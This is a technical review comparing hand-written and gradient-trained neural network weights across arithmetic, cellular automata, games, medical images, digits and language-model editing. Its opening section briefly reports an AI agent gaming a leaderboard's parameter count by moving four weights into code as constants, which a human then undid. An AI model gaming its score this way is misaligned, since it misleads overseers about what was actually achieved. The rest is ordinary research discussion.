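On the leaderboard, the smallest hand-specified network has 10 parameters and the smallest trained one has 62. Smaller networks of both kinds have appeared since. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026) describes a trained network with 57 parameters (Claude is Anthropic's language model). *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports a hand-specified network with five, which an AI agent designed from the rules in eight minutes. All four networks got every test sum right.

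| | Hand-specified | Trained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier leaderboard entries | 36 | 311 | 8.6 |
| Best on the leaderboard | 10 | 62 | 6.2 |
| Smallest reported elsewhere | 5 | 57 | 11.4 |

These ratios depend on what counts as a parameter. AdderBoard counts each distinct weight once and ignores fixed positional signals, so contestants can move information out of the weights and into the architecture. The 36-parameter network has 95 nonzero weights if its identity matrices are included. In a later session, Ganesan's agent reduced the count to one by rewriting four weights as constants in the code, and Ganesan restored it to five. The description length in the Occam bound would have to include the architecture, so a five-parameter network may need a much longer description than its parameter count suggests.

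The trained networks also contain a lot of design. Zarechnev and Claude started with 242 parameters and reduced that number in 12 steps, often after noticing a pattern in the trained weights. For example, their network places the ten digits at equal distances along an arc, which takes three parameters instead of the 20 needed to learn two coordinates for each digit.

They also had to change the training data. A carry passes through a position only if the two digits there add up to 9, which happens one time in ten, so a carry that runs through nine positions turns up less than once in a billion random sums. All three runs of a 74-parameter version succeeded when the training data included many more long carries and then gradually returned to ordinary sums. Only about one run in ten of a similar network had succeeded with fewer long carries and a less stable schedule. A hand-specified adder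 handles long and short carries the same way, so its designer does not need to find rare examples.

Zarechnev and Claude compare their 57-parameter network with hand-specified networks of 36 to 40 parameters. They call the difference a "discoverability gap" and attribute it to not knowing the solution in advance. They treat 36 as the smallest possible size, but a working 36-parameter network shows only that the minimum is 36 or lower. Designers have since built networks with 10 and then 5 parameters, so the gap has widened.

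### The Game of Life

For the Game of Life, researchers have both set the weights by hand and learned them by gradient training in the same architecture. The game takes place on a grid of live and dead cells. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three comes to life, and every other cell is dead at the next step. In *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) hand-built a network that applies these rules. The network has 25 parameters and is convolutional, meaning that it applies the same weights to every 3×3 patch of the grid.

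Here is one setting of those parameters that works. Let N be the number of live neighbours, and let C be 1 if the cell itself is alive and 0 if it is dead. The first layer gives every neighbour a weight of 2 and the cell a weight of 1, so its units receive s = 2N + C. The cell is alive at the next step exactly when s is 5, 6 or 7, and three units can detect this:

h₁ = ReLU(s − 4)
h₂ = ReLU(s − 6)
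g = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂)

| Situation | s | h₁ | h₂ | g | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead cell, two neighbours | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | dead |
| Live cell, two neighbours | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | alive |
| Dead cell, three neighbours | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | alive |
| Live cell, three neighbours | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | alive |
| Dead cell, four neighbours | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 | dead |

g is also 0 for smaller and larger values of s. A final unit turns g into an output near 0 or 1. The formula h₁ − 2h₂ also computes XOR, and it works for both tasks because each needs an output that rises and then falls.

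Springer and Kenyon trained 64 networks with this architecture from random starting weights, each on a million random boards. Three learned the rule. None learned to predict two or more steps ahead, although a larger hand-specified network of the same type can do that perfectly. With three times as many filters, more than half the networks learned the one-step rule. For three or more steps, even 24 times as many filters were not enough for more than half to succeed.

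Ten random boards of 32×32 cells, with each cell equally likely to be alive or dead, would almost certainly contain all 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of a 3×3 patch. A program that recorded the outcome for each pattern would then contain the whole rule, so too few examples cannot be the reason training fails. As with parity, the examples are enough to determine the rule, but the search fails to find it. The recording program also has no hand-specified weights. It relies only on the fact that nothing outside the patch affects the outcome, which the designers of the convolutional network also built in.

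Whether training finds a solution depends heavily on the starting weights. When Springer and Kenyon took starting weights that had led to a solution and flipped the sign of one weight, training failed about 20% of the time. When they flipped one sign in a finished solution and trained again, about 90% of the networks failed to recover.

Much of the difficulty comes from the ReLU function. In *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, Ahmed and Davis (2026) compared ReLU with nine other functions in networks of the same minimal shape. None of the 16 runs with ReLU succeeded. Squaring the sum and SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero, each succeeded in 94% of runs. In a second experiment, a quadratic function with adjustable coefficients succeeded in all 128 runs, though it increased the parameter count to 34.

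Quadratic functions suit this rule because 2 − (s − 6)² is positive when s is 5, 6 or 7 and negative for every other whole number. One quadratic unit can therefore do the work of at least two ReLU units, whose contributions must cancel precisely. Ahmed and Davis chose the alternatives to ReLU because they suspected it was poorly suited to interval rules. Their results suggest that a designer who knows the rule's rough shape can get most of the benefit without setting any weights by hand. The result for the 25-parameter ReLU network shows only that this one combination of architecture and training method is unreliable.

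### Shortest paths in a graph

Hand-built networks are not always smaller than trained ones. In *Off-Distribution Generalization of Transformers for Shortest Paths*, Wang, Westover and Zhao built one transformer by hand and trained another to find the shortest distance between two points in a graph, a set of points joined by edges. The hand-built network carries out breadth-first search, the standard method. Each point's vector lists the points it can reach, starting with its direct neighbours. In every layer, head j adds the neighbours of point j to the list of each point that can already reach j. Another head adds 1 to an output in each layer where point 1 can reach point 2, and the distance follows from the total. The network's mean squared error is below 0.000001.

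For graphs of 15 points, the hand-built design has 15 layers with 16 heads each and uses 62 numbers per token. The trained network has 11 layers with two heads each, uses 64 numbers per token, and has 550,433 parameters in total. It was trained on 314 million examples and reached a mean squared error of 0.0016, so it was typically off by about 0.04 of an edge. Its input was also harder to use, because it received a plain list of edges, whereas the hand-built network received each point's neighbours already arranged in a table.

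The two networks differ more when the destination changes. In the hand-built network, a designer can change it by making the last head check a different entry in the list. The trained network had learned only the distance from point 1 to point 2, and its squared error rose to 0.55 for other destinations on that path. Brief further training on small graphs reduced this to 0.015 for those graphs, and the network also did fairly well on on-path destinations in larger graphs. For destinations off the path, which it had never seen in training, the squared error was between 47 and 73. Wang and colleagues tried to work out what the trained network was doing but found it too large and complicated.

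They also perturbed some of the hand-specified weights and found that gradient training could restore low error. Training can therefore reach this kind of solution from nearby weights, but the experiment does not show whether it would do so from random weights.

### A trained network that runs programs

*Can You Train a Computer?* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) shows that training can find general procedures as well as narrow ones. The task is to execute programs in SUBLEQ, a language with only one type of instruction. Each instruction has three numbers, a, b and c. It subtracts the contents of memory cell a from those of cell b, then jumps to instruction c if the result is zero or negative. Otherwise, it continues with the next instruction. Given enough memory, this is sufficient to write any program.

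In 2023, Papailiopoulos and five colleagues published a hand-specified transformer that executes one such instruction each time it runs. It takes as input the program, the memory and the number of the current instruction, and it outputs updated versions of all three, which become the next input. The first layer fetches the instruction, the second fetches the two values, and later layers subtract, store the result and select the next instruction. The design had nine layers, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, later produced a version with four.

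An early attempt to train such a network failed, and Papailiopoulos gave up after a couple of weeks. In 2026 he tried again with Claude Code, and they successfully trained an ordinary transformer with 4.9 million parameters to predict the steps of a machine with 32 memory cells that hold values from −128 to 127. They trained it only on single steps, mostly from random programs. It correctly predicted all of about 3,700 held-out steps and more than 99.5% of about 800 longer runs, including Fibonacci numbers, division and square roots. One square root took 61 consecutive steps, all of them correct. The training data included some single steps from multiplication programs, but the network had never seen any program run from start to finish.

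This is good evidence that gradient training can find a rule that works far beyond its examples, although the training needed some help. Only two of the 33 numbers in the input change at each step, so a network that just copies its input is already 94% correct. Papailiopoulos and Claude Code therefore weighted errors on the changed numbers 100 times as heavily as other errors. They also reduced the vocabulary from about 65,000 tokens to 256, which Papailiopoulos considers perhaps the most important change. Nearly all of the few remaining mistakes were in copying values that should have stayed the same.

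The trained network is much larger than the adders above, and nobody tried to find the smallest one training could produce. The result is therefore consistent with the Game of Life experiments, in which wider networks also succeeded where minimal ones failed.

### Learned weights that match a construction

In one well-studied case, training arrived at the weights that people had worked out by hand. The task is linear regression, performed by a transformer that receives N example pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a new input x, and has to predict the matching y. All the pairs in a sequence follow the same linear rule, y = Wx, but W changes from sequence to sequence, so the network has to infer it from the pairs.

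One way to do this is to start with W = 0 and take a single step of gradient descent on the squared error. The prediction for the new input is then

ŷ = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

where η is again the learning rate and xᵢ · x is the sum of the products of matching entries. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, noticed that an attention layer can compute exactly this if it skips the conversion of scores into shares. The designer makes xᵢ the key, x the query and yᵢ the value, and scales the output by η/N. The layer then carries out a step of gradient descent on the examples in its input, although its own weights stay fixed.

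They then trained the same kind of layer from small random weights on a stream of new regression tasks, with ten examples and ten input numbers per task. The trained layer's error became identical to that of the hand-specified one, even on inputs larger than any in training. The weights also matched once they corrected for rescalings that leave the function unchanged. As a check, they averaged the trained and hand-specified weights, and the resulting layer worked equally well. Averaging the weights of two networks that solve a task in different ways usually produces a network that performs badly.

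This layer has no nonlinear function and only one head, so training has few other good solutions to find. Deeper networks did better than repeated plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues found that training had added a step that transforms the inputs so that the descent converges faster. They could explain this improvement on their first idea because they had a construction to compare the trained networks with.

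The match may not extend to ordinary language models. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) points out that the construction's weight matrices are mostly zeros, while those of real pretrained transformers have far fewer zeros. The weights of real transformers also keep changing throughout training instead of settling on the specific values the construction requires.

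Even on a small task, a trained network may behave like a hand-built one but work differently inside. In a comment on *Teaser*, an earlier post about the hard-coded language networks, a reader describes hand-writing a network that chose the best move in a simple grid game. Gradient training later found a very different algorithm. One reason was that the hand-built network gave the possible moves almost equal scores, which was enough to pick the right one, whereas the training loss was lower when the scores were further apart. The reader advised looking at the trained network before assuming it uses the same method.

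### Size and the number of examples

Building a network by hand proves that a solution exists and puts an upper bound on the size of the smallest one. It doesn't show how many examples a learner would need, and neither do most of the trained networks compared here. In every comparison where the task has exact rules, the researchers could generate as much training data as they liked and did not look for the smallest amount that would work. AdderBoard sets no limit on training data, so a trained entry with 57 parameters could have used more examples than one with 6,080.

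Designers and trainers both had the complete rule, which designers used to set the weights and trainers used to generate unlimited data. Measuring a difference in sample efficiency would require limiting the data, for instance by giving a designer and a learner the same 100 sums without revealing that the task is addition.

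## Game-playing networks written from the rules or trained from play

Experience in a game is easy to count in steps of play. A network that learns by playing needs these steps, while a designer who writes the network's weights from the rules may need none. In November 2026, researchers compared the two approaches directly, using language models as the designers. They started with well-known games, then used games that no model could have seen before.

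### Three miniature Atari games

Takehi and colleagues used three games from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games on a 10×10 grid. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play and scores by knocking out bricks. In Asterix, the player collects treasure and avoids enemies. In Seaquest, a submarine shoots enemies, picks up divers and has to surface for air. GPT-6 Astra received each game's rules and source code and had to return every weight of a network in a single reply. The Breakout network has 20,486 weights and two hidden layers of 32 units. Astra had no tools, so it couldn't run the network or play the game.

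For comparison, Takehi and colleagues trained networks of the same architecture with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. PPO lets the network play, makes the actions that led to more reward more likely, and limits how much each update can change the network's behaviour. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports the scores in the first two columns below, which come from the original experiment. Astra's scores there are averages over 1,000 games. The last column comes from the replication by Goworek and colleagues.

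| Game | Astra's network, no play | PPO, 500 million steps | Astra's networks in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 25.3 | 514, 550 and 307 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 55.2 | 66 on average |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 88.9 | 26 |

The network with hand-written weights clearly outperformed the trained one only in Breakout. The two performed about equally well in Asterix, and the trained network did much better in Seaquest.

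Astra's Breakout network follows the ball. Its input marks the cells that hold the paddle, the ball and the ball's trail, which together show where the ball is heading. Goworek and colleagues found that the first layer uses only six of its 32 units. Two track the ball's direction, and the other four predict the column where it will come down after bouncing off the walls. The second layer then moves the paddle towards that column. Its incoming weights are in the hundreds, up to 1,000, so its units are either fully on or fully off. The network ignores the bricks but still scores, because a ball that stays in play keeps hitting them.

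A few units can predict where the ball will land because every grid cell has its own input. A designer can work out the landing column for each cell beforehand and store it as a weight. Suppose the ball is in column 3, four rows above the paddle, and moves one column to the right with each row. It will land in column 7, so the weight from that cell can be 7. Near a wall, the designer follows the bounce and enters the resulting column instead. The same geometry gives the landing columns for the whole grid without any training games, and the whole network needs only 815 nonzero weights. A network that learns from play has to find such weights cell by cell, and the weights from an input that is never active during training receive no gradient.

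### Baselines and ordinary code

Maier credits Takehi and colleagues with releasing complete logs, which confirm that Astra had no tools beyond those each experiment allowed, but questions how much the scores can show. Astra wrote only one network per game, so luck may have played a part. The researchers trained the opponents themselves, and nobody tested the same strategy written as ordinary code.

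In the replication, all three of Astra's Breakout networks scored well, although one was much weaker than the others. To check that Astra had not memorised a Breakout network, Goworek and colleagues also asked it for networks for two new versions of the game, one mirrored left to right and one upside down. These networks averaged 515 on both versions, whereas Astra's network for standard Breakout scored 0.5 and 0.0 on them. Astra must therefore have worked from the code it was reading.

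A bigger problem is that the Breakout comparison is probably between a good design and a poorly tuned learner. Goworek and colleagues point out that a tuned version of PPO reached about 679 points on MinAtar Breakout in a 2024 paper by Kong and colleagues. Scoring and set-up may differ between the two experiments, but the learner's 25 points after 500 million steps is probably far from the best training can do. Even so, the design took no steps of play.

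When Goworek and colleagues used the same prompt but asked for a Python program instead of a network, every model's programs scored higher than its networks. Astra's networks scored between half and two-thirds as much as its programs. The gap was much larger for other models. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, wrote a Breakout program that scored 580 and a network that scored about 31. Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, averaged 439 with its programs and between 19 and 68 with its networks. Most of the program scores come from a single run, but differences of this size are unlikely to be chance. These models could write programs that played Breakout well but had trouble expressing the same play in weights.

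*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) found a similarly large difference between designers. In six of its tasks, a model must write a network's weights from scratch, without any gradient training. These tasks include networks for Breakout and Go. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.863 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.829, but the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored only 0.369 and DeepSeek v4-flash scored 0. The models' scores differed more on writing weights than on any of the benchmark's other four tracks.

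### Go with and without trial runs

In Go, players surround territory with stones and capture groups of stones that have no empty points next to them. Takehi and colleagues had Astra write a network with 1.5 million weights for a small 9×9 board. This time Astra could run Python, and in one condition it could also run its network up to 50 times while designing it. *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* (Toumbourou, 2026) reports that Astra used these tools to play practice games, analyse the games it lost and edit the weights. According to Maier, the finished network tracks the empty points next to each group, the groups that are one move from capture, and enclosed empty points, which protect a group. Toumbourou compares such features with the hand-crafted techniques that researchers used before deep learning.

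| Opponent | Games won with no trial runs | Games won with 50 trial runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two small PPO networks | 54–55% | 81–84% |
| A PPO network of the same size, trained on 20.5 million games | 26–43% | 70–79% |

Astra's network lost most of its games to a trained network of the same size when Astra had no trial runs, but won most of them when it had 50. Fifty runs are very few compared with 20.5 million games, but the designer learned from them which of its ideas failed in play, which the rules of Go do not reveal. Maier notes that each condition produced only one network, so some of the improvement may be luck. The opponents also used no search and were not established Go programs, so the results are not evidence about strong play.

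*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026) describes the 50 runs as extra computation that the network used when choosing a move. This is hard to reconcile with Maier's account, in which each budget had its own network and there was no search during play. The gain is therefore better evidence for the value of feedback to the designer than for the value of extra computation during play.

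### When a written network needs to plan

Garrido Merchán ran experiments to find where game-playing networks written from the rules stop working. The experiments include no trained networks, but they help explain why a designer can know all the rules of a game and still produce a poor player. Language models wrote ten networks, for games ranging from Nim to chess endgames. For games with few enough positions, a separately written program checked the network's move in every position.

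Nim is easy because its winning strategy is a short formula. Players take turns to remove any number of objects from one pile, and whoever takes the last object wins. The formula applies XOR to each column of digits in the pile sizes, written in binary. If every result is 0, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, the player to move can win. Piles of 1, 4 and 6 are 001, 100 and 110, which gives 011, and the winning move reduces the 6 to 5, because 001, 100 and 101 give 000. The network computes XOR with the same two-unit formula as the example at the start of this report, works out the size each pile would need to be to make every result 0, and gives the highest score to a legal move that produces such a size. It has 4,323 parameters and plays perfectly from every position in its range.

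Most games have no such formula. For tic-tac-toe, the designer wrote conditions such as "this move completes a line" and gave the more urgent ones much larger weights, so that winning always takes priority over taking a good square. These conditions chose a correct move in most positions. For the others, a program found the right move by exhaustive search, and the network stored it in a unit that responds only to that position. Tic-tac-toe needed about 18 of these exceptions per 1,000 positions, and Dots and Boxes needed about 136. Each exception adds bits to the network's description, so the network becomes more like a lookup table as the number of exceptions grows.

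This approach failed in chess endgames. When a single move could decide the game, the hand-written conditions found the right move in 84.9% of cases in one endgame and 100% in the other. But winning can take as many as 16 moves in the first and ten in the second, and in full games against the best defence the networks won only 0.57% and 9.13% of the time. An opponent with the same hand-specified evaluation of positions and a search two moves deep (one by each side) won every game against them. A larger network could store the right move for every position and play perfectly, so the difficulty is finding a compact set of weights that lets the network plan ahead in one pass.

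In this study, "written from the rules" is less strict than it sounds. The definition forbids designers to revise weights after observing the network's behaviour, but the models that built the ten main networks could run code and test their work repeatedly. In six further attempts, with models of different sizes from three companies, the same kinds of game were easy and the same kinds were hard.

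### Twenty unpublished games

MinAtar, Go and chess are public, so a language model may have read a lot about how to play them. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Jens Lehmann used 20 unpublished game families, each a set of rules with six to 12 levels. The player sees a 64×64 grid in 16 colours and responds with buttons or clicks. Some families involve navigating a maze whose state changes, while others depend on matching colours within a budget, on timing, or on something the screen doesn't show. The games are in the style of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of grid games whose rules players must discover, but here the designers received the rules.

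About half of the levels in each family, always including the last, were held out, as were five of the ten renderings, which are different ways to draw the same level. A new rendering may turn the board, change the shapes of objects and swap the colours, but the rules stay the same. Before the designers read the game's source code, Lehmann removed the held-out levels, the held-out renderings and any code that solves the game. Automatic removal left leaks or broke the code in 18 of the 20 families, and Lehmann corrected these errors before the main study began.

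Each test started either at the beginning of a held-out level or after a few random moves, so memorised solutions rarely worked. Replaying the solution of the most similar known start solved 2.5% of tests, and repeating the best pattern of one or two actions solved 3.9%.

All the networks in the main comparison had the same architecture, with 57,289 parameters. The first layers detect local patterns and give each cell information about the rest of its row and column. Another layer then runs 128 times with the same weights, passing information between neighbouring cells each time. In a maze, a designer can have this layer start with a mark on the goal and copy it to neighbouring open cells at each repetition. The mark spreads along the corridors, and the number of repetitions it takes to reach the player gives the distance to the goal. This gives the network some of the ability to plan that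 Garrido Merchán's networks lacked. The final layers add a memory of 64 numbers and choose an action or a place to click.

Nine language models from OpenAI and Anthropic designed the networks. They had no tools, and a sandbox blocked them from training, fitting, searching over weights or simulating the game during construction. Each model had a single attempt in one condition, and in another could revise its network up to three times after receiving reports on how the network had failed on the known levels.

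GPT-6 Astra's networks did best, solving 40% of the tests on held-out levels at the first attempt and 56% after feedback. Lehmann gives a wide 95% confidence interval for the second figure, 40% to 71%, because success varied so much between games and between attempts. About half of the 60 networks Astra designed with feedback solved at least half of their tests. The other three strong designers (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra) reached between 33% and 43%. Averaged over the four designers, the networks solved 89% of tests in the easy families, 40% in the medium ones, 27% in the hard ones and none in the single very hard family.

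### Learned weights in the same network

Lehmann then trained the same network on the levels the designers had seen. One learner copied a planner, a program that finds the shortest solution from any position. The learner played, the planner computed what the learner should have done in each position it reached, and training adjusted the weights towards those answers. Another learner copied the designers' Python programs in the same way. A third used PPO, with a reward only for completing a level. The table compares the three learners with Astra's networks after feedback.

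| How the network got its weights | Known levels, known renderings | Known levels, new renderings | Held-out levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Astra | 79% | 78% | 56% |
| Copying the planner | 92% | 13% | 11% |
| Copying the designers' programs | 89% | 15% | 10% |
| PPO | 46% | 12% | 8% |
| Copying the planner, with altered colours and orientations | 21% | 21% | 9% |
| Copying the planner on all levels and renderings | 92% | 94% | 90% |

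The learners that copied a teacher mastered the levels they had trained on but failed on almost all the others. They also failed on the mastered levels when the graphics changed. This change lowered the performance of the network that had copied the planner by 79 percentage points, compared with one point for Astra's networks and two to eight for those of the other strong designers. The difference arises in the first layers, where 73% of the written networks' colour channels treat many colours alike, for example by applying the same pattern detector to at least eight. In the learned networks, every channel responds differently to each of the 16 colours, because walls of different colours are different inputs during training.

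A learner can in principle be taught that colours don't matter. In the fifth row of the table, the training screens had randomly swapped colours and, where the game allowed it, mirrored or rotated boards. With this training, the network no longer did worse on new renderings, but it learned only about a fifth of its training levels. Lehmann limited the training time, so a longer run might have done better. PPO's training was also tightly limited, to two million steps per family, compared with 500 million in MinAtar.

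The last row is a capacity check, with the held-out levels included in the training data. It isn't a fair test of learning, but it shows that the architecture can solve 90% of the tests with the right weights, well above Astra's 56%. An unfamiliar palette cut even this network's score from 90% to 26%, so it depended on having seen the right colours. Astra's networks lost almost nothing when the palette changed.

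### Networks of the designers' own making

The fixed architecture may have held the designers back. After seeing the first results, Lehmann added a condition in which they could also choose the units and connections. They built each network from permitted operations, such as convolutions, products, maxima and loops of up to 256 repetitions, with a limit on total size. For comparison, the same models also wrote Python programs, some without these limits and others with nearly the same limits on loops and arithmetic as the networks. All figures are for held-out levels after feedback.

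| Designer | Fixed network | Own architecture | Limited program | Unrestricted program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 56% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 43% | 84% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | 68% | 87% | 97% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 33% | 74% | 87% | 98% |
| Average | 42% | 79% | 91% | 99% |

Letting designers choose the architecture nearly doubled the average score, and most of the gain came from being free to arrange the connections. When designers could use only the fixed network's operations but connect them as they liked, the average was already 73%. Most of these networks were no larger than the fixed one, so size does not explain the gain.

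The new networks look very unlike trained ones. Of their parameters, 93% are exactly zero, and 90% of the rest are small whole numbers or powers of two. In the fixed network, 97% of the written weights are zero. Many units in the new networks perform logical operations. When signals are 0 or 1, multiplying two signals computes "and", and subtracting a signal from 1 computes "not". Lehmann concludes that the designers had written programs in the form of networks, with fixed loops instead of branches. The study's rules encouraged this by barring designers from fitting or searching, which left them little choice but to work out each weight by reasoning.

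Lehmann also trained these architectures of Astra's from random weights on the known levels. The trained networks solved 1% of the tests on held-out levels, compared with 89% for the written weights. In nine of the 20 networks, at least 99% of the weights received no gradient at the start because an early unit was stuck, much like the inactive ReLU units that can stop a small network from learning XOR. Training worked better in the fixed architecture, so the 1% result mainly shows that hand-made circuits are hard to train. When Lehmann trained some of the written networks in the fixed architecture further with PPO, they usually lost most of their skill.

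The network format was mostly a disadvantage on these games. Limited programs scored about 11 points higher than networks, but the effect of the format alone could be larger or smaller, because the programs also had some extra operations and were written in a familiar language. The networks were also slower, taking about 36 milliseconds per step on one processor thread, compared with 0.8 for an unrestricted Python program. The order was the same on 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, which were harder. The strong designers' programs solved between 43% and 75% of tests on held-out levels, their own architectures between 13% and 42%, and the fixed network at most 8%.

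### Weights or access to the rules

The designers in Lehmann's study had the same source code whether they wrote weights or Python. Their programs solved almost everything and their networks did not, so the designers already had the knowledge behind the networks' success before they chose any weights. The results for individual games fit this. At the first attempt, a designer's network solved at least half of the tests only in games where the same designer's program did too, which held in all 19 such cases with the fixed network and all 51 with a free architecture. Resistance to new colours and shapes isn't unique to written weights, since Astra's programs also did no worse on new renderings. The source code Astra received described how the game draws the screen, and its instructions warned that the test would use unfamiliar variants.

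The learners had much less information than the designers. They trained on between 15 and 30 level starts per family and positions close to them. Unlike the designers, they had a perfect teacher, but it gave them only the right action in each position, not what the action depended on. For example, the designers' programs solved over 99% of the tests on held-out levels, but networks trained to imitate those programs on the known levels solved only 10%.

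In MinAtar the trained networks had no shortage of experience. PPO could play an unlimited number of games, so it could have encountered every consequence of the rules. Its poor score in Breakout reflects the quality of its search and tuning. Writing the weights from the rules still saves experience for anyone who has a game's source code and can't run hundreds of millions of steps, but a Python program saves just as much and scores higher.

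Two further experiments would help explain the weights themselves. The first would use the rules to generate thousands of new levels and train the fixed network on them, to measure how many levels a learner needs to match the designer. The capacity check cannot measure this because its training data included the test levels. The second would ask a language model to write weights from only the screens, actions and rewards that a learner sees, without the source code. Lehmann left the discovery of unknown rules for future work, and Takehi and colleagues also supplied the source code in MinAtar.

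Games also favour designers because the code that draws the screen defines exactly what a wall or a paddle looks like, so a designer can specify perception as precisely as strategy. Lehmann suggests natural images as a harder test, because no source file contains the rules for recognising what they show.

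## Image and language networks written from limited examples

Nobody has an exact rule for telling a handwritten 4 from a 9, or a healthy lung from a diseased one. A designer who writes a network for such a task must rely on general knowledge, examples, or reports of how earlier attempts went wrong.

### Medical images the designer never saw

Radiology textbooks describe what many diseases look like. To test whether such descriptions are enough, Lindholz, Ruppel and colleagues (*Weight-Space Programming for Medical Imaging*, 2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra write small classifiers in a single reply, without tools or images. Each network applies ten 3×3 filters to a 28×28 image and averages each filter's response within each cell of a 7×7 grid. For each diagnosis, each filter has one weight per cell, which counts for or against that diagnosis. The networks have between 591 and 6,974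 weights in all. The researchers also trained the same network on labelled images.

The table gives the area under the curve, or AUC. For a yes-or-no question, this is the chance that the network scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Task | Written by Opus 5.5 | Written by Astra | Trained on 256 labels | Trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 0.822 | 0.854 | 0.914 | 0.934 |
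| Cancer, breast ultrasound | 0.670 | 0.677 | 0.820 | 0.841 |
| Abdominal organs, CT (average of three tasks) | 0.757 | 0.732 | 0.893 | 0.974 |
| 14 findings, chest X-ray | 0.552 | 0.538 | 0.553 | 0.654 |
| Uterus bent forward or backward, MRI | 0.764 | 0.136 | – | 0.996 (117 labels) |

Most of the written networks did clearly better than guessing, but training on 256 labels beat them on every task except the 14 chest findings, where no method worked well with that many labels. Training may also beat them with fewer labels, but Lindholz and colleagues did not test smaller sets for these tasks.

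Opus's training data apparently included information about the breast ultrasound dataset itself, as well as general radiology. Its answer began by correctly stating that about 73% of the images in that dataset are normal or benign, which the prompt did not mention. Knowing this share does not raise the AUC, but it is unclear how much else about the dataset Opus had memorized. The MRI images became public only in February 2026, so they are unlikely to have been in either model's training data.

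Astra's MRI networks scored far below chance because they reversed the two classes. They compared the upper part of the image with the lower part, on the assumption that the cervical canal would be in the lower part, but these images are laid out differently. Reversing the sign of the output would raise the AUC from 0.136 to 0.864, which is better than Opus's result. Astra had no labelled images, and a handful would have revealed the mistake.

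Ordinary photographs are harder still. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* reports that networks Opus 5.5 wrote for raw CIFAR-10 pixels classified only 21% to 28% of images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Opus did much better when a pretrained image encoder first turned each photograph into tokens. It looked at five training images for each token, named the objects in them, and used its counts of those objects to write a table that classified 96.1% of images correctly. Gradient training on the same tokens did about as well with 100 labels, so most of the improvement came from the encoder.

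### Handwritten digits with 50 rounds of feedback

Toumbourou had Claude Fable 5.2 set all 5,994 weights of a small convolutional network for recognising MNIST digits, with feedback from real images. The first layer has eight 5×5 filters, and the second has 16 that detect patterns in the first layer's output. After each of these layers, the network keeps only the largest value in every 2×2 block. This leaves 16 feature maps of 4×4 cells, and the last layer gives each of their 256 values a weight for each digit.

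Claude had 50 attempts to write code that set the weights, under rules that banned fitting, regression and searching. After each attempt, it received the network's loss and accuracy on 10,000 training images and a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network mistook each digit for each other digit. It never saw the images or any test results. The network with the lowest training loss was then tested.

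In the best of three runs, Claude started with line detectors at four angles. A filter for horizontal lines can have positive weights in its middle row and negative weights above and below, so it responds to a thin stroke but outputs zero on blank paper. The second layer recorded where these strokes occurred, and the last layer held a hand-drawn template for each digit. A template for 7 might add points for a horizontal stroke at the top and subtract them for one at the bottom.

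This first network classified 71% of the training images correctly. It misclassified 28% of the 6s as 4s and 27% of the 2s as 8s. Claude then added detectors for corners and for loops, which 6s have and most 4s lack. By step 18, the network's test accuracy was 83%.

The larger gain came from measuring the data, which took 22 of Claude's 50 attempts. Claude's only detailed feedback was the confusion matrix, but a designer can use it to measure features by building a network for that purpose rather than to classify digits. If the network outputs 0 whenever a certain stroke is present and 1 otherwise, its confusion matrix shows how many images of each digit contain the stroke. The designer can then convert these counts into weights by taking log-odds. If a stroke appears in 80% of 7s and 20% of other digits, its weight for 7 is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. At step 31 Claude rebuilt the last layer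 from its measurements, which brought test accuracy to 89%, and final adjustments raised it to 91.3%.

The other two runs progressed similarly and ended at 88.3% and 91.2% accuracy. All three were still improving when they reached the limit on attempts, and all scored higher than the 82% from comparing images with average digits.

Claude obeyed the ban on fitting within its code, but adding up log-odds from measured frequencies is naive Bayes, a standard statistical method. The feedback also carried a lot of information about the 10,000 labelled images. With about 1,000 images of each digit, one confusion matrix can carry up to about 710 bits, so 50 of them can carry up to about 36,000, more than the roughly 33,000 bits in the labels themselves.

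The experiment therefore shows no saving in examples. The same network reached about the same accuracy after 50 training steps with Adam, which take seconds at most on a network this small. Convolutional networks of roughly this size usually classify at least 98% of MNIST digits correctly once training converges, so the written network makes several times as many mistakes.

### Sixteen examples for a language model

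Skianis and Likas (2026) ran the closest test at an equal number of examples in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They had stronger models edit the 494 million weights of a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to teach it a task. The six tasks were giving a word's antonym, naming a country's capital, putting a verb in the past tense, translating an English word into French, doubling a number, and adding 7 to a number.

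The designer received 16 solved examples. It could run the small model at most 50 times, on up to 64 texts each time, and could not compute gradients. The edited model was then tested on 114 to 190 new items. The test prompt contained only the item and the labels "Input" and "Output", with no examples or instructions. The unedited model mostly copied the input and scored 0% to 3%.

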